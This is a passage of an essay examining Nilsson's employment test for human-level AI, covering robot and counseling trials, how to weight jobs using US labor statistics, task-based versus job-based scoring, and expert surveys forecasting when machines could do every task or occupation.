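The robot would still lose a job as a housekeeping cleaner within a day. If the three chores were equally difficult and its failures independent, it would complete all three in fewer than one home in five. A hotel cleaner makes a dozen or more beds in a shift and also scrubs bathrooms, a task Figure did not test. Figure ran the trial itself and chose chores it had prepared for.

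Results look worse for kitchen work. *RoboCasa365* (2026) is a benchmark with 365 household tasks in 2,500 simulated kitchens. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) reports a test by the benchmark's maintainer of one recent system on 50 of the tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The system succeeded in 354 of 1,500 attempts, or 23.6 percent. It moved an object from the sink to the counter 29 times out of 30, but put a mug in place at the coffee machine only five times and turned off the stove only four times. It never fetched the toast or arranged the tea. This is a single system and may not be the best available, but the tasks it never completed require several steps in the right order, as nearly all kitchen work does.

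In June 2026, *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) described a robot in Wuhan that fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes. It worked in a model apartment, whereas the coffee test requires a house the robot has never entered. The manufacturer had begun testing a first batch of 100 in households. By October, a San Francisco company was offering cleaning by humanoid robot as a service, according to *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026). Paying customers are some evidence that the work is acceptable, though early customers may be paying partly for the novelty.

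Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, propose a separate five-level scale for physical ability, modeled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. It runs from machines that help with a few elementary tasks to humanoid robots that do any task without human intervention. They placed the field between the first and second levels in 2025. The warehouse robots and Figure's trial show why a single level is hard to assign, since a machine can be commercially useful at one task and very poor at another.

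### Taxis without drivers

Machines have gone further toward taking over driving than any other physical occupation. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, but only within set areas of certain cities. In its own analyses, the company has found that its cars are in fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers.

Judged on safety alone, driverless taxis would do the job at least "acceptably", but they couldn't do all of it if a regulator barred them from freeways because some kept driving into stretches closed for construction.

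A failure of ability would cause such a ban, even though the ban might look like a matter of adoption, which Nilsson wanted to keep out of the score. A human driver who finds a row of cones across the road understands that she should stop, even if she has never seen that arrangement before. Failing to stop would be the sort of mistake that Davis warned about in exams written for people, because no examiner would think to check for it.

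Whether Waymo's cars can do a taxi driver's job depends on what the job includes. Many drivers go years without leaving the city, and a company could hire one to work only there. A driver in Los Angeles who refused to use the freeway would lose many fares. Taxi drivers also lift suitcases into the trunk and help frail passengers to the door, which a car without arms can't do. Counting by job title reduces all this to a success or a failure, and either result hides which parts of the job the cars can do.

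### Counseling and persuasion

Work with people is mental work, so limiting the test to mental work does not exclude it. Researchers who leave out physical tasks generally still want to include social ability. Morris and colleagues worry that a purely economic definition could miss emotional intelligence. Burnell and colleagues include social cognition among their ten faculties but note that good tests of it are scarce.

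Of the jobs on Nilsson's list, marriage and family counselor probably looked safest from machines in 2005. *When ELIZA Meets Therapists* (Hatch et al., 2025, *PLOS Mental Health*) compared replies from ChatGPT and 13 experienced therapists to 18 short descriptions of couples with problems. The 830 participants who read replies could rarely tell which came from the machine, and they generally rated ChatGPT's higher on qualities that therapists consider central to their work, such as empathy and a good working relationship with the client.

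The experiment is strong evidence that a program can write what people regard as a good counselor's reply, but weaker evidence that it can do the job, because the participants judged single written answers and were not couples in treatment. A counselor has to keep the trust of two people who disagree about what happened between them, and may need months to find out that an argument about money is really about something else. She also has to notice what neither mentions, such as one partner's fear of the other. A trial suited to Nilsson's test would assign couples to a machine or a therapist and survey them a year later about how they were getting on.

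Like Turing's game, the design also tested whether people could spot the machine. That is irrelevant to the employment test, because a machine that saved as many marriages as a good counselor would be doing the job even if everyone recognized it at once.

Persuasion would be easier to judge by its results. A charity could have its professional canvassers and an AI program ask similar groups of people for donations, then compare the amounts raised. This would test the program on work that employers pay people to do.

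Persuading strangers is a large part of a retail salesperson's or sales engineer's job, but a machine that won a persuasion contest might still be unable to do either job. A salesperson also handles returns from angry customers, and a sales engineer must know whether a pump will fit the customer's pipes. A shop also wouldn't want a salesperson who talks people into buying things they return the following week. A test of work should reward the amount of persuasion a good employer would want, which may be less than a machine could produce.

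### When the customer wants a person

A machine with all of a counselor's skill might still fail to keep her clients, because some people want to be understood by someone who has been married, or who could at least be hurt by the same things. Brooks argued that machines would have to be likable and understandable to be adopted at all, and that we would not let them into our lives if they seemed too foreign for us to treat with empathy.

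Evaluators can measure a machine's skill separately from clients' preference for a person. Couples who have agreed to either a human or a machine counselor could receive counseling in writing, without knowing which kind they have. If the machine's couples do worse, the machine is less skilled. If they do equally well, the evaluators can repeat the trial and tell all the couples which kind they have. Any difference that appears only then comes from couples knowing that their counselor is a machine.

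The second result would matter to a clinic, because a client who doesn't believe that her counselor cares may stop being frank, which makes the counseling less effective. The clinic could reasonably reject the machine's work. But a person with the same skill would have succeeded by giving the same replies, so the failure isn't evidence that the machine lacks intelligence. The machine also couldn't honestly make up the difference by pretending to be human, which is the kind of deception that Hayes and Ford hoped to get rid of.

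A few occupations require the worker to be human. People still pay to watch chess grandmasters, although programs play better, because they enjoy seeing what a human mind can do under pressure. A program can't fill that role, however well it plays. This shouldn't count as a failure of intelligence, since no amount of intelligence would make the program human. A test of human-level AI should leave such jobs out or list them separately.

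Critics could easily abuse an exception for jobs that depend on a human doing them. Whenever a machine learned to do a job, they could say that the job's value had always come from having a human do it. But people who prefer to buy bread from a human baker still mostly want the bread. One way to limit the exception is to ask, before testing any machine, whether an employer could describe a good result without mentioning who produced it. An employer could do so for a clean room, an accurate audit or a patient who is washed, fed and calm. None of Nilsson's 22 jobs seems to depend entirely on a human doing it, although the counselor, the home health aide and the tour guide may depend on it in part. Preferences also change with familiarity, as they did for many bank customers who once wanted to receive their cash from a teller.

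Legal responsibility is another reason a capable machine might not get the job. In many places only a licensed person may practice as a marriage counselor, and an audit may need the signature of an examiner whom the authorities can punish. If the law requires a human signature, a machine is excluded however good its audit is. Morris and colleagues regard such legal obstacles as non-technical and leave them out of their definition. Nilsson's distinction between capability and replacement leaves them out too.

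Some of what we call responsibility is a skill. A counselor has to recognize when a threat is serious enough to break a client's confidence, and Brooks's care robot has to decide what to do about the wet pajamas. Evaluators can test whether a machine makes these decisions well, but not whether it deserves to be sued. The law may not need the machine to deserve that, because the duty to pay for mistakes can pass to a company. If a driverless taxi enters a closed road, a regulator has no human driver to discipline, but it can fine or restrict the firm.

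## How to count the jobs machines can do

Once evaluators have decided which jobs to include and have tested machines on them, they still have to combine the results into one score. Nilsson asked for the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably, but he gave no rule for adding the jobs up. In symbols, his fraction is

F = Σ(w × c) / Σw.

Here c is 1 if machines can do a job acceptably and 0 if they can't, w is the job's weight, and Σ means the sum over every job on the list. If every weight is 1, F is the share of job titles on the list that machines can do acceptably. With other weights, the same machines can get a very different score.

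### Titles, workers or wages

Equal weights suit Nilsson's purpose fairly well, because a geographer's job is evidence of what people can do even though hardly anyone is a geographer. But the score then depends on how the compilers of the list divided up the work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2025 Occupation Profiles* have separate titles for college teachers of economics, geography and political science, and for the helpers of six construction trades, but a single title for home health aides and personal care aides. A machine that could teach college economics could probably learn to teach political science without much trouble, and it would get a point for each.

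Weighting each occupation by its number of workers removes this problem, because splitting an occupation in two doesn't change the total number of workers. F is then the proportion of workers whose jobs machines could do, which is probably how most people understand a headline about the share of jobs machines can do.

A third option is to weight each job by its total wages (the number of workers times their average pay). F is then the share of the country's wage bill that goes to jobs machines could do. This comes closest to measuring economic value, but wages also depend on how scarce a skill is and how much bargaining power workers have. A badly paid job, such as looking after a confused old man, can still be hard.

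Counting jobs by workers, wages or title can change which of two jobs would add more to the score if machines could do it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the United States had 155.5 million employees in about 830 occupations in May 2025. Home health and personal care aides made up 2.8 percent of employees and software developers 1.1 percent, so the aides' job would add more than twice as much to a score based on workers. But developers earned $148,100 a year on average, and aides earned less than a third of that. In a score based on wages, the developers' job would add 2.3 percentage points and the aides' job less than 2. If each title counted equally, each job would add about 0.12 points.

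Large occupations further widen the gap between counting by title and counting by workers. The five largest in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for the largest occupations, May 2025* are home health and personal care aides, retail salespersons, fast food and counter workers, general and operations managers, and registered nurses. Machines that could do only those five jobs would cover 0.6 percent of job titles and 12 percent of workers.

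### An example with Nilsson's titles

Suppose, for illustration, that machines can do six of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample: financial examiner, computer programmer, paralegal, proofreader, geographer and receptionist. Counting by job title, the score is 6 ÷ 22, or 27 percent.

Seven of the 22 job titles are enough to show the effect of the other weights. The figures are for May 2025 and come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, except those for proofreaders, which are in Wagedex's *Proofreaders and Copy Markers Salary* (2026), a page that republishes the bureau's data.

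| Job | Can machines do it? (supposed) | Employees | Average yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial examiner | Yes | 67,830 | $106,240 |
| Computer programmer | Yes | 92,230 | $105,170 |
| Proofreader | Yes | 4,580 | $54,800 |
| Meeting and convention planner | No | 142,860 | $66,520 |
| Lodging manager | No | 42,620 | $78,740 |
| Home health aide | No | 4.3 million | $32,150 to $46,590 |
| Retail salesperson | No | 3.9 million | $32,150 to $46,590 |

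The last two rows use the bureau's pay range for the eight lowest-paid of the ten largest occupations. Machines can do three of these seven jobs, or 43 percent of the titles. But only 164,640 of the 8.55 million workers, or 1.9 percent, hold those three jobs, and they earn between 4 and 6 percent of the wages.

With all 22 titles the gap is smaller, mainly because receptionists outnumber the workers in the other five supposedly automated jobs combined. If we assume generous round figures of 1.1 million receptionists, 400,000 paralegals and 2,000 geographers, the six jobs employ about 1.67 million people, while the four jobs marked "No" in the table employ 8.39 million. The share by workers is therefore below 17 percent, and counting the security guards, dishwashers, cleaners and others would lower it further. If we also assume generous average pay of $42,000 for receptionists, $75,000 for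 paralegals and $100,000 for geographers, the share by wages is at most about 25 percent.

Several of Nilsson's job titles have no exact match in the official figures. The bureau counts home health aides together with personal care aides, and it counts sales engineers but has no "procurement and sales engineer". Its survey leaves out private households, the self-employed and most farms, so it misses most farm workers. The 4,580 proofreaders therefore don't include freelancers, and the 4.3 million aides don't include those whom families hire directly.

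The match for Nilsson's computer programmers matters most, although it looks like the easiest. The bureau counts 92,230 "computer programmers" and, separately, 1,687,890 "software developers". Programmers mainly write code to a design, whereas developers also create the design. Someone reading Nilsson's list in 2005 might well have thought of both as computer programmers. If machines could do both jobs, and the evaluators counted both under Nilsson's title, the score for the seven jobs would rise from 1.9 to 18 percent when weighted by workers, and from about 5 percent to between 40 and 49 percent when weighted by wages. The score would rise this much even if the machines were no better at the other jobs. Anyone who publishes a weighted score should therefore also publish the matches.

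The bureau counts part-time and full-time employees alike, and it usually calculates yearly pay by assuming 2,080 hours of work. Multiplying the number of employees by yearly pay therefore overstates total wages in occupations with many part-time workers, such as retail sales, which makes the share for desk jobs look slightly too small.

Testing every job on a list of 1,500 would also be very expensive, so in practice evaluators would test a sample. If Nilsson had drawn his 22 titles at random, success at six of them would suggest, with 95 percent confidence, that machines could do between about 13 and 48 percent of the whole catalog. He chose the titles himself, so even that range is doubtful. Anyone tracking progress from year to year would need a much bigger sample, because 22 jobs are too few to detect a rise of five percentage points.

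### Why most of the tasks is not enough

Nilsson's formula requires a yes-or-no judgment about whether a machine can do each job, and the answer may be no even if the machine is good at every part of the job. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks, a machine does each one correctly 95 percent of the time, and failures are independent. The chance that it does all 20 correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, it would have to do each task correctly about 99.5 percent of the time.

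Real failures are rarely independent, which can raise or lower the chance that a machine completes a whole job. If a machine that averages 95 percent success across a job's 20 tasks failed at all of them on the same days, it would complete the job on 95 percent of days. If it instead did 19 tasks perfectly and always failed at the twentieth, its average would be the same, but it would never complete the job. An employer could then give the twentieth task to a person. Under Nilsson's rule, neither the person nor the machine would be doing the original job, although the employer might need far fewer people.

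The calculation is also too harsh in one respect, because people make mistakes over 20 tasks too, but they notice and correct many of them. If the machine corrected four out of five of its own errors, its success rate on each task would rise from 95 to 99 percent, and its chance of completing all 20 would rise from 36 to 82 percent. Skill at checking can therefore matter more than a small improvement in doing the work. Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. A financial examiner who misspells a bank's name can fix it the next day, but an aide who gives a patient the wrong pills may be unable to undo the harm.

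An obvious alternative is to give partial credit, replacing the yes or no with t, the fraction of a job's tasks that machines can do:

F(tasks) = Σ(w × t) / Σw.

Counting tasks instead of whole jobs usually gives a higher score, and sometimes a much higher one. If machines could do 19 of the 20 tasks in every job, the share of tasks would be 95 percent and the share of jobs zero. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in the 950 occupations they studied. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cites an estimate by Anthropic that machines could automate nearly 75 percent of programmers' tasks. Counting tasks would score that as nearly three-quarters of a job, while Nilsson's formula would score it as zero.

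Giving partial credit for jobs a machine can partly do is better for seeing progress early, while counting only whole jobs better shows when an employer could manage without a person. Reports on automation often switch between the two methods without explanation. "AI can do half of all work" may mean half the tasks in every job or every task in half the jobs, which would affect workers quite differently.

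### What task lists and exposure scores measure

Measuring t requires a list of tasks for each job, and most researchers take theirs from O*NET. According to an OECD chapter by Dorsey and Oppler, specialists in testing people for jobs, O*NET describes nearly 1,000 occupations and more than 20,000 occupation-specific tasks. It also describes the same work more generally, as about 2,000 detailed activities, 300 broader ones and 23 very broad ones.

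O*NET's *Proofreaders and Copy Markers* lists tasks such as marking errors with standard printers' marks, correcting omissions and inconsistencies, and reading corrected proofs to check that all the corrections were made. The list is a useful outline of the job, but it doesn't set a standard. An evaluator would still have to decide how many errors a proofreader may miss in a hundred pages, and whether to compare the machine with a beginner or an expert. Dorsey and Oppler point out that the requirements of an occupation change over a career, so machines may do the entry-level version of a job long before they can do the rest.

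They also mention things people must be able to do to hold any job, such as dressing, buying groceries and getting to work. O*NET leaves these out because no employer needs to list them. A computer doesn't need to buy groceries, but O*NET could likewise leave out abilities that it does need, which is the problem Davis found in exams written for people.

Dorsey and Oppler proposed asking teams of computer scientists, psychologists and workers to judge which of these tasks AI could do. If every occupation had a licensing exam of 160 questions, the teams would face about 160,000 judgments, few of which would help them assess a different occupation. Dorsey and Oppler therefore suggested choosing one occupation from each of O*NET's 23 job families and checking whether judgments about general activities led to the same conclusions as judgments about specific tasks. If they did, researchers could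 apply the general judgments to the rest of the economy.

Even experts who agree perfectly can all be wrong, as Newell and his colleagues' expectations about chess suggest. Dorsey and Oppler say that to establish whether the judgments are valid, one must compare them with how AI systems actually perform the activities in the occupations concerned.

Studies of "exposure" to AI are an easier substitute. They score each occupation by how much of its work the technology might affect. Broady and colleagues compare two such scores. Frey and Osborne (2017) used a machine-learning model to estimate the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, and concluded that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk, meaning a probability above 70 percent. Other economists did a similar calculation with data on individual jobs rather than whole occupations and put only 9 percent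 at risk, largely because people with the same job title do different things.

Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) instead analyzed 200,000 anonymous conversations between people and Microsoft's Copilot from 2024. They matched the conversations to work activities in O*NET and gave each occupation an "AI applicability" score. A high score means people successfully used Copilot for a wide range of the occupation's activities.

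Broady and colleagues' tables include five of the titles in Nilsson's sample:

| Job | Frey and Osborne's probability | AI applicability score | Change in employment, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roofer's helper | 0.72 | 0.01 | −42% |
| Proofreader | 0.84 | 0.38 | −33% |
| Dishwasher | 0.77 | 0.02 | −8% |
| Maid and housekeeping cleaner | 0.69 | 0.01 | −8% |
| Geographer | 0.25 | 0.35 | −1% |

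The two scores disagree about four of the five jobs, mainly because they measure different things. Frey and Osborne asked about any computer-controlled machine, including robots, whereas Copilot can't do physical work such as washing dishes. Neither score is a value of c or t. The proofreader's 0.38 isn't the share of the job that Copilot can do, and 0.84 isn't the share of a trial that a machine has passed.

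One component of the applicability score shows how easily such numbers can be misread. Conversations matched to a roofer's helper's activities ended successfully 94 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for a proofreader's, even though Copilot isn't better at roofing than at proofreading. Only about 2 percent of the helper's work turned up in the conversations, and users presumably brought Copilot the part it could help with.

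People's use of Copilot is also evidence of what a person can do with a machine, not what the machine can do alone. A geographer who asks for help with a report chooses the question, supplies the data and rejects bad answers. Exposure scores are a reasonable guide to where work may change and which jobs evaluators should test next, but only a trial of the job can settle whether c is 1.

### Where to set the pass mark

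A claim to have built human-level AI needs a pass mark. Three have been published, two in Nilsson's article and one in Wikipedia's summary of the test.

| Pass mark | Where it comes from | What it requires | Result in the example with 22 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary jobs | Nilsson's rule | c = 1 for every job | Fail |
| Most paid tasks | Nilsson's summary | F(tasks) above 50 percent | Unknown, because the example counts only whole jobs |
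| One economically important job | Wikipedia's paraphrase | c = 1 for a single job, at a human standard or better | Pass, if any of the six is important enough |

The weights make no difference to the strictest threshold, because F is 100 percent exactly when machines can do every job. They hardly matter to the weakest threshold either, since one success is enough. They do matter for everything in between, including the 80 percent of jobs that Nilsson later used in a forecast. For example, machines might be able to do 80 percent of jobs, counted by title, while most people still worked in the other 20 percent.

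The ability to do one job is too weak a test of human-level AI. Connecting telephone calls was once an economically important job that employed many people, and automatic exchanges built from electrical switches did it faster than the operators. Those exchanges would count as human-level AI under this test.

The strictest mark has the opposite fault, because a single odd job can keep machines from ever meeting it. If machines could do every job except tour guide, most people would suspect something peculiar about the job or the trial rather than say that AI was still below human level. "Most paid tasks" avoids both faults but is the hardest to check, because every task needs a weight, such as the hours people spend on it. Machines could also pass it without being able to do a single whole job.

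### Capability and payrolls

Employment figures don't measure c, though they are much easier to get than trial results. Nilsson ruled out using them when he made the test one of capability, and recent American data support his decision.

Broady and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2024, employment rose by about 4 percent, to 8.62 million, in the occupations with the highest AI applicability scores. In those with the lowest scores, it fell slightly below its 2019 level. Average pay rose by more than 20 percent in both groups. Judging AI's capability by these employment changes would imply that it was better at manual work than at writing.

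The individual jobs are no easier to interpret. Of Nilsson's five job titles in the paper, roofer's helper lost the largest share of its workers, though AI systems do hardly any of that work. The pandemic, the building trade and employers' choice of job titles are all more plausible causes than robots. Proofreading lost a third of its workers, and AI is a credible cause, but publishers were cutting proofreaders long before they had language models.

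The average change in employment depends on how occupations are weighted. Broady and colleagues report that employment fell by an average of 3 percent in the occupations that Frey and Osborne had put at high risk, and by 6 percent in those at moderate risk. These averages give each occupation equal weight, and the high-risk group includes people who work as models, whose numbers rose by 131 percent. Without that one small occupation, the average fall in the high-risk group would also be about 6 percent.

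The paper stops in 2024, before AI systems could carry out long pieces of work by themselves. Later figures for programmers are more suggestive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National employment and wage data from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* put the number of programmers at 109,870 in May 2024 and 92,230 a year later, a fall of 16 percent. The number of software developers rose by 2 percent over the same year. Machines may have taken over the plain coding and left the design to people, or employers may have given more of their staff the title of software developer. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations. They also lag behind events, since each year's estimate combines surveys from the previous three years.

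Employers can cut jobs because of AI without any machine doing the work. Broady and colleagues cite a report on layoffs in which the firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas suggested that technology companies were shifting money from some jobs to AI, even where AI wasn't replacing the jobs themselves. Oracle, for instance, began layoffs in March 2026 that could affect 20,000 to 30,000 people while it spent more on data centers. Those people may have lost their jobs because of spending on AI, but the layoffs aren't evidence that c is 1 for any of them.

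Jobs can also stay on payrolls after machines become able to do them. A company with such a machine may keep its experienced staff and stop hiring beginners, so total employment falls only as people retire. It may also need years to rewrite its procedures. Payrolls measure what is happening to workers, which is as important as what machines can do but is a separate question.

### A list that keeps changing

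Nilsson's catalog was a snapshot of jobs in 2005, and the employment weights have shifted a great deal since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* lists 18,070 proofreaders. The nearest comparable count of financial examiners, in the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2003*, was 22,720. By 2025 there were 4,580 proofreaders and 67,830 financial examiners. The bureau has changed its methods since the earlier counts, so the comparison is rough, but the shifts are far too large for the new methods to explain.

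If a list had only these two jobs, and machines could do the proofreader's but not the examiner's, the score by workers would be 18,070 ÷ 40,790, or 44 percent, with the old numbers as weights. With the 2025 numbers, the same machines would score 4,580 ÷ 72,410, or 6 percent. If publishers employed fewer proofreaders because of the machines, then the machines' success lowered their score.

If employers immediately replaced people in every job that machines could do, a current list of jobs would be nearly useless as a measure of capability. People would work only in jobs that machines couldn't do, so a score weighted by number of workers would always be zero, however capable the machines became. A score with current weights measures how many people still do work that a machine could do. It can fall because machines are worse than evaluators thought or because employers have adopted them.

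If the list of jobs and their weights are fixed, the score can fall only if machines lose an ability. A fixed list suits Nilsson's purpose better, and it fits his 2009 remark about what employers "now" pay people to do. Statisticians face a similar choice when they measure inflation. They can track the price of the same basket of goods for decades, which keeps prices comparable, but the basket will eventually include goods few people still buy, such as typewriters. Or they can keep updating the basket, which makes prices less comparable over time.

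A fixed list of jobs goes out of date in the same way, as Brynjolfsson's point about occupations newer than 1940 shows. Evaluators could keep the old list, start a new one about every ten years, write down the duties each time, and report the score on both. A system that did well on the old list and badly on the new one would probably have mastered particular jobs without being able to learn others. People who build occupational benchmarks face the same choice when they decide which occupations to include.

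Robin Hanson's image of machines as a rising sea helps show what each kind of list leaves out. In the passage Nilsson quoted, gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on high ground, and tasks that people and machines can do equally well are at the shore. The water rises when machines get cheaper as well as when they get smarter.

Nilsson's formula doesn't include price. If a robot could clean hotel rooms acceptably for ten times a cleaner's wages, c would be 1, but the job would still be dry land on Hanson's map. If the robot's price then fell by 95 percent, to half a cleaner's wages, the sea would cover the job but Nilsson's score wouldn't change. Hanson's map is therefore better for predicting unemployment, but a test of whether machines have reached human level can leave price out.

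Nilsson added that automation might create new and higher peaks in this landscape, meaning new jobs that are harder for machines to do, which would slow the effects of the flood. A list of jobs fixed in 2005 would omit these new jobs. Machines could therefore reach a score of 100 percent while large numbers of people still earned their living in jobs that weren't on the list.

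## How forecasters came to ask about the automation of all work

Finding out what share of jobs machines can do requires slow, expensive trials, while asking experts when machines will be able to do all of them requires only an email and a definition. Researchers have put such questions to thousands of people since 2012, and most of their definitions refer to professions, occupations or paid tasks. The wording often resembles Nilsson's, but only some of the researchers who used it said they got it from him.

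### Who took the idea from Nilsson

In October 2009 a group of researchers met at the University of Tennessee to plan a roadmap toward artificial general intelligence. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) reported that human intelligence is too varied to allow a complete and detailed measure of progress toward it. The group could agree only on a "pragmatic, high-level goal", for which they quoted the summary of Nilsson's 2005 article, with its claim about most paid tasks and its advice to build educable systems. The twelve authors included Goertzel and J. Storrs Hall, who wrote about Nilsson's test for the Foresight Institute.

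The group adopted Nilsson's goal but proposed a different way to reach it. Their roadmap follows human mental development from infancy to adulthood, as the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky described it, with seven test scenarios along the way. It comes closest to Nilsson's advice in its first requirement, that a general system take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming it, though the system may change its own structure, even dramatically. Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, did not meet this standard. Engineers would have had to rewrite much of it to move it to insurance or a call center, which the group compared to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

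The other writer who clearly adopted the employment test was Muehlhauser, in a 2013 essay for MIRI. He leaned toward it over three rival definitions because he thought it would "do for now", but he expected to choose a new definition within twenty years, as general intelligence drew nearer. Brynjolfsson and Wang also quoted Nilsson, but disagreed with him.

The large surveys of AI researchers have a different documented source. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, wrote that they had consulted all previous surveys of AI experts and based their definition on one by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Their 18 references do not include Nilsson. OpenAI's 2018 charter, a short statement of principles that defines general intelligence by "most economically valuable work", cites nobody. Both definitions resemble Nilsson's, but the resemblance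 is the only link. People who want a practical definition of "human-level" are likely to think of jobs whether or not they have read him. Simon did so in 1965, when he predicted that machines would do any work a man can do.

### Nilsson's own dates

Nilsson declined to give a precise date for human-level AI in his 2009 manuscript, but a few years later he gave three dates in answer to Alexander Kruel. Kruel published a series of interviews about the risks of AI from 2011 to 2013, according to Gyrodiot (2020) in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. He asked Nilsson by what years there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress.

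The three other computer scientists in Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* gave no date. Peter Bentley called human-level intelligence "a largely meaningless phrase", and David Plaisted and Hector Levesque said they had no idea. Nilsson also objected to the question. He said intelligence has many components, and machines were already better than people at some of them, such as chess and symbolic integration in calculus. But he then recalled his employment test and instead estimated when AI would be able to perform around 80 percent of human jobs at least as well as people do. He gave a 10 percent chance by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2100.

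This version has the clear pass mark that the 2005 article lacked, and it sets a higher standard for each job than "acceptably" did. Nilsson still didn't say how to weight the jobs. One reader of the interview asked whether flossing horses' teeth should go on the list if just one person does it for pay.

Kruel also asked how long a human-level machine would need to make itself vastly superhuman. Nilsson assumed that the employment test also measured superhuman intelligence, and put the chance at 5 percent within hours, 50 percent within days and 90 percent within five years. He warned that his answers might be hasty. The test is poorly suited to measuring superhuman intelligence, because a machine that can barely do every job and one that does every job a thousand times better both score 100 percent.

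### From most professions to every task

Müller and Bostrom's survey, run in 2012 and 2013, defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. He suspected that researchers who did not specialize in general intelligence would be more cautious, so he asked a larger sample a question with much the same definition. The median year for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 2061 among his AI experts and 2065 among his roboticists.

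Grace and her colleagues made the definition much stricter in their 2016 survey, where HLMI meant that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They pointed out that, all else equal, earlier surveys with less demanding definitions should have produced earlier dates. Yet Walsh's respondents, who had an easier milestone, gave dates a few years later than the machine learning researchers whom Grace and her colleagues surveyed. The two groups were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people pay little attention to the exact definition and instead answer a vague question about machines catching up with humans.

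The 2016 survey also introduced a milestone closer to Nilsson's test. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents got this question and others got the one about tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the full wording of both questions for the 2023 round. The researchers told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Nilsson made the same distinction in 2005. For single tasks, such as folding laundry, the researchers defined feasibility more precisely, as whether one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do the task in less than a year if it chose to.

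*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an essay by a former employee of AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, compares the results of the three published rounds. The dates are the years by which the combined forecast gives a 50 percent chance.

| Survey | Researchers who took part | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
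| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved in the first six years, then moved thirteen years closer in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In 2023 about 15 percent of the researchers the group contacted took part. Of these, 1,714 answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the question about occupations. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, ran another round in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed its results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

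The researchers derived these dates from three estimates per person. Half the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of reaching the milestone. The others gave the probability of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three estimates and averaged the curves. The two formats should give the same forecast, but in 2023 people who supplied years forecast a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 17 years, while people who supplied probabilities forecast the same chance within 34 years. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the researchers weight them equally.

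### Why "every occupation" came decades after "every task"

Grace meant the word "task" to be very general, so that an entire occupation would count as one complicated task. On that reading, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and for any year t

P(every occupation is automatable by t) ≥ P(every task is automatable by t).

The respondents' answers break this rule by a wide margin in all three rounds. In 2023, the date at which they put the odds at 50% was 69 years later for occupations than for tasks. Respondents were randomly assigned one of the two questions, so the two groups should have held similar views. The gap also appears in more than one part of the world. In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and full automation in 104, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected them in 74 and 169.

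Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but suggest several possibilities, including a difference in the instructions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the others may have allowed for a catastrophe. The former employee finds this hard to believe, because the catastrophe would have to be both likely and severe enough to set AI back by decades, and COVID wasn't that severe. Most respondents also probably didn't read the question closely enough to notice what it left out.

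Respondents may instead have been thinking about adoption. Despite the instruction, some may have taken "full automation of labor" to describe what employers have done and "high-level machine intelligence" to describe what a machine can do. If so, they expected employers to keep hiring people for more than half a century after machines could do the work better and more cheaply. A commenter on the essay thought competition would prevent this, because a company with a human chief executive would make decisions more slowly than a rival that had automated the post. That is a reasonable objection to the forecast, but respondents may still have been making it.

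The survey contains good evidence against another suggestion, that people took "tasks" to mean mental tasks and "occupations" to include manual work, and thought robots would lag far behind. The 39 sample tasks included physical ones, and the respondents expected a machine to be able to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, well before HLMI. The researchers also asked people in the occupations group to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. If dexterity were the main obstacle, one would expect many plumbers and roofers, and few programmers or managers, who don't need it. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences with 77, health care practitioners (some of whom, such as surgeons, do need dexterity) with 56, management with 49, and the arts, entertainment and media with 39.

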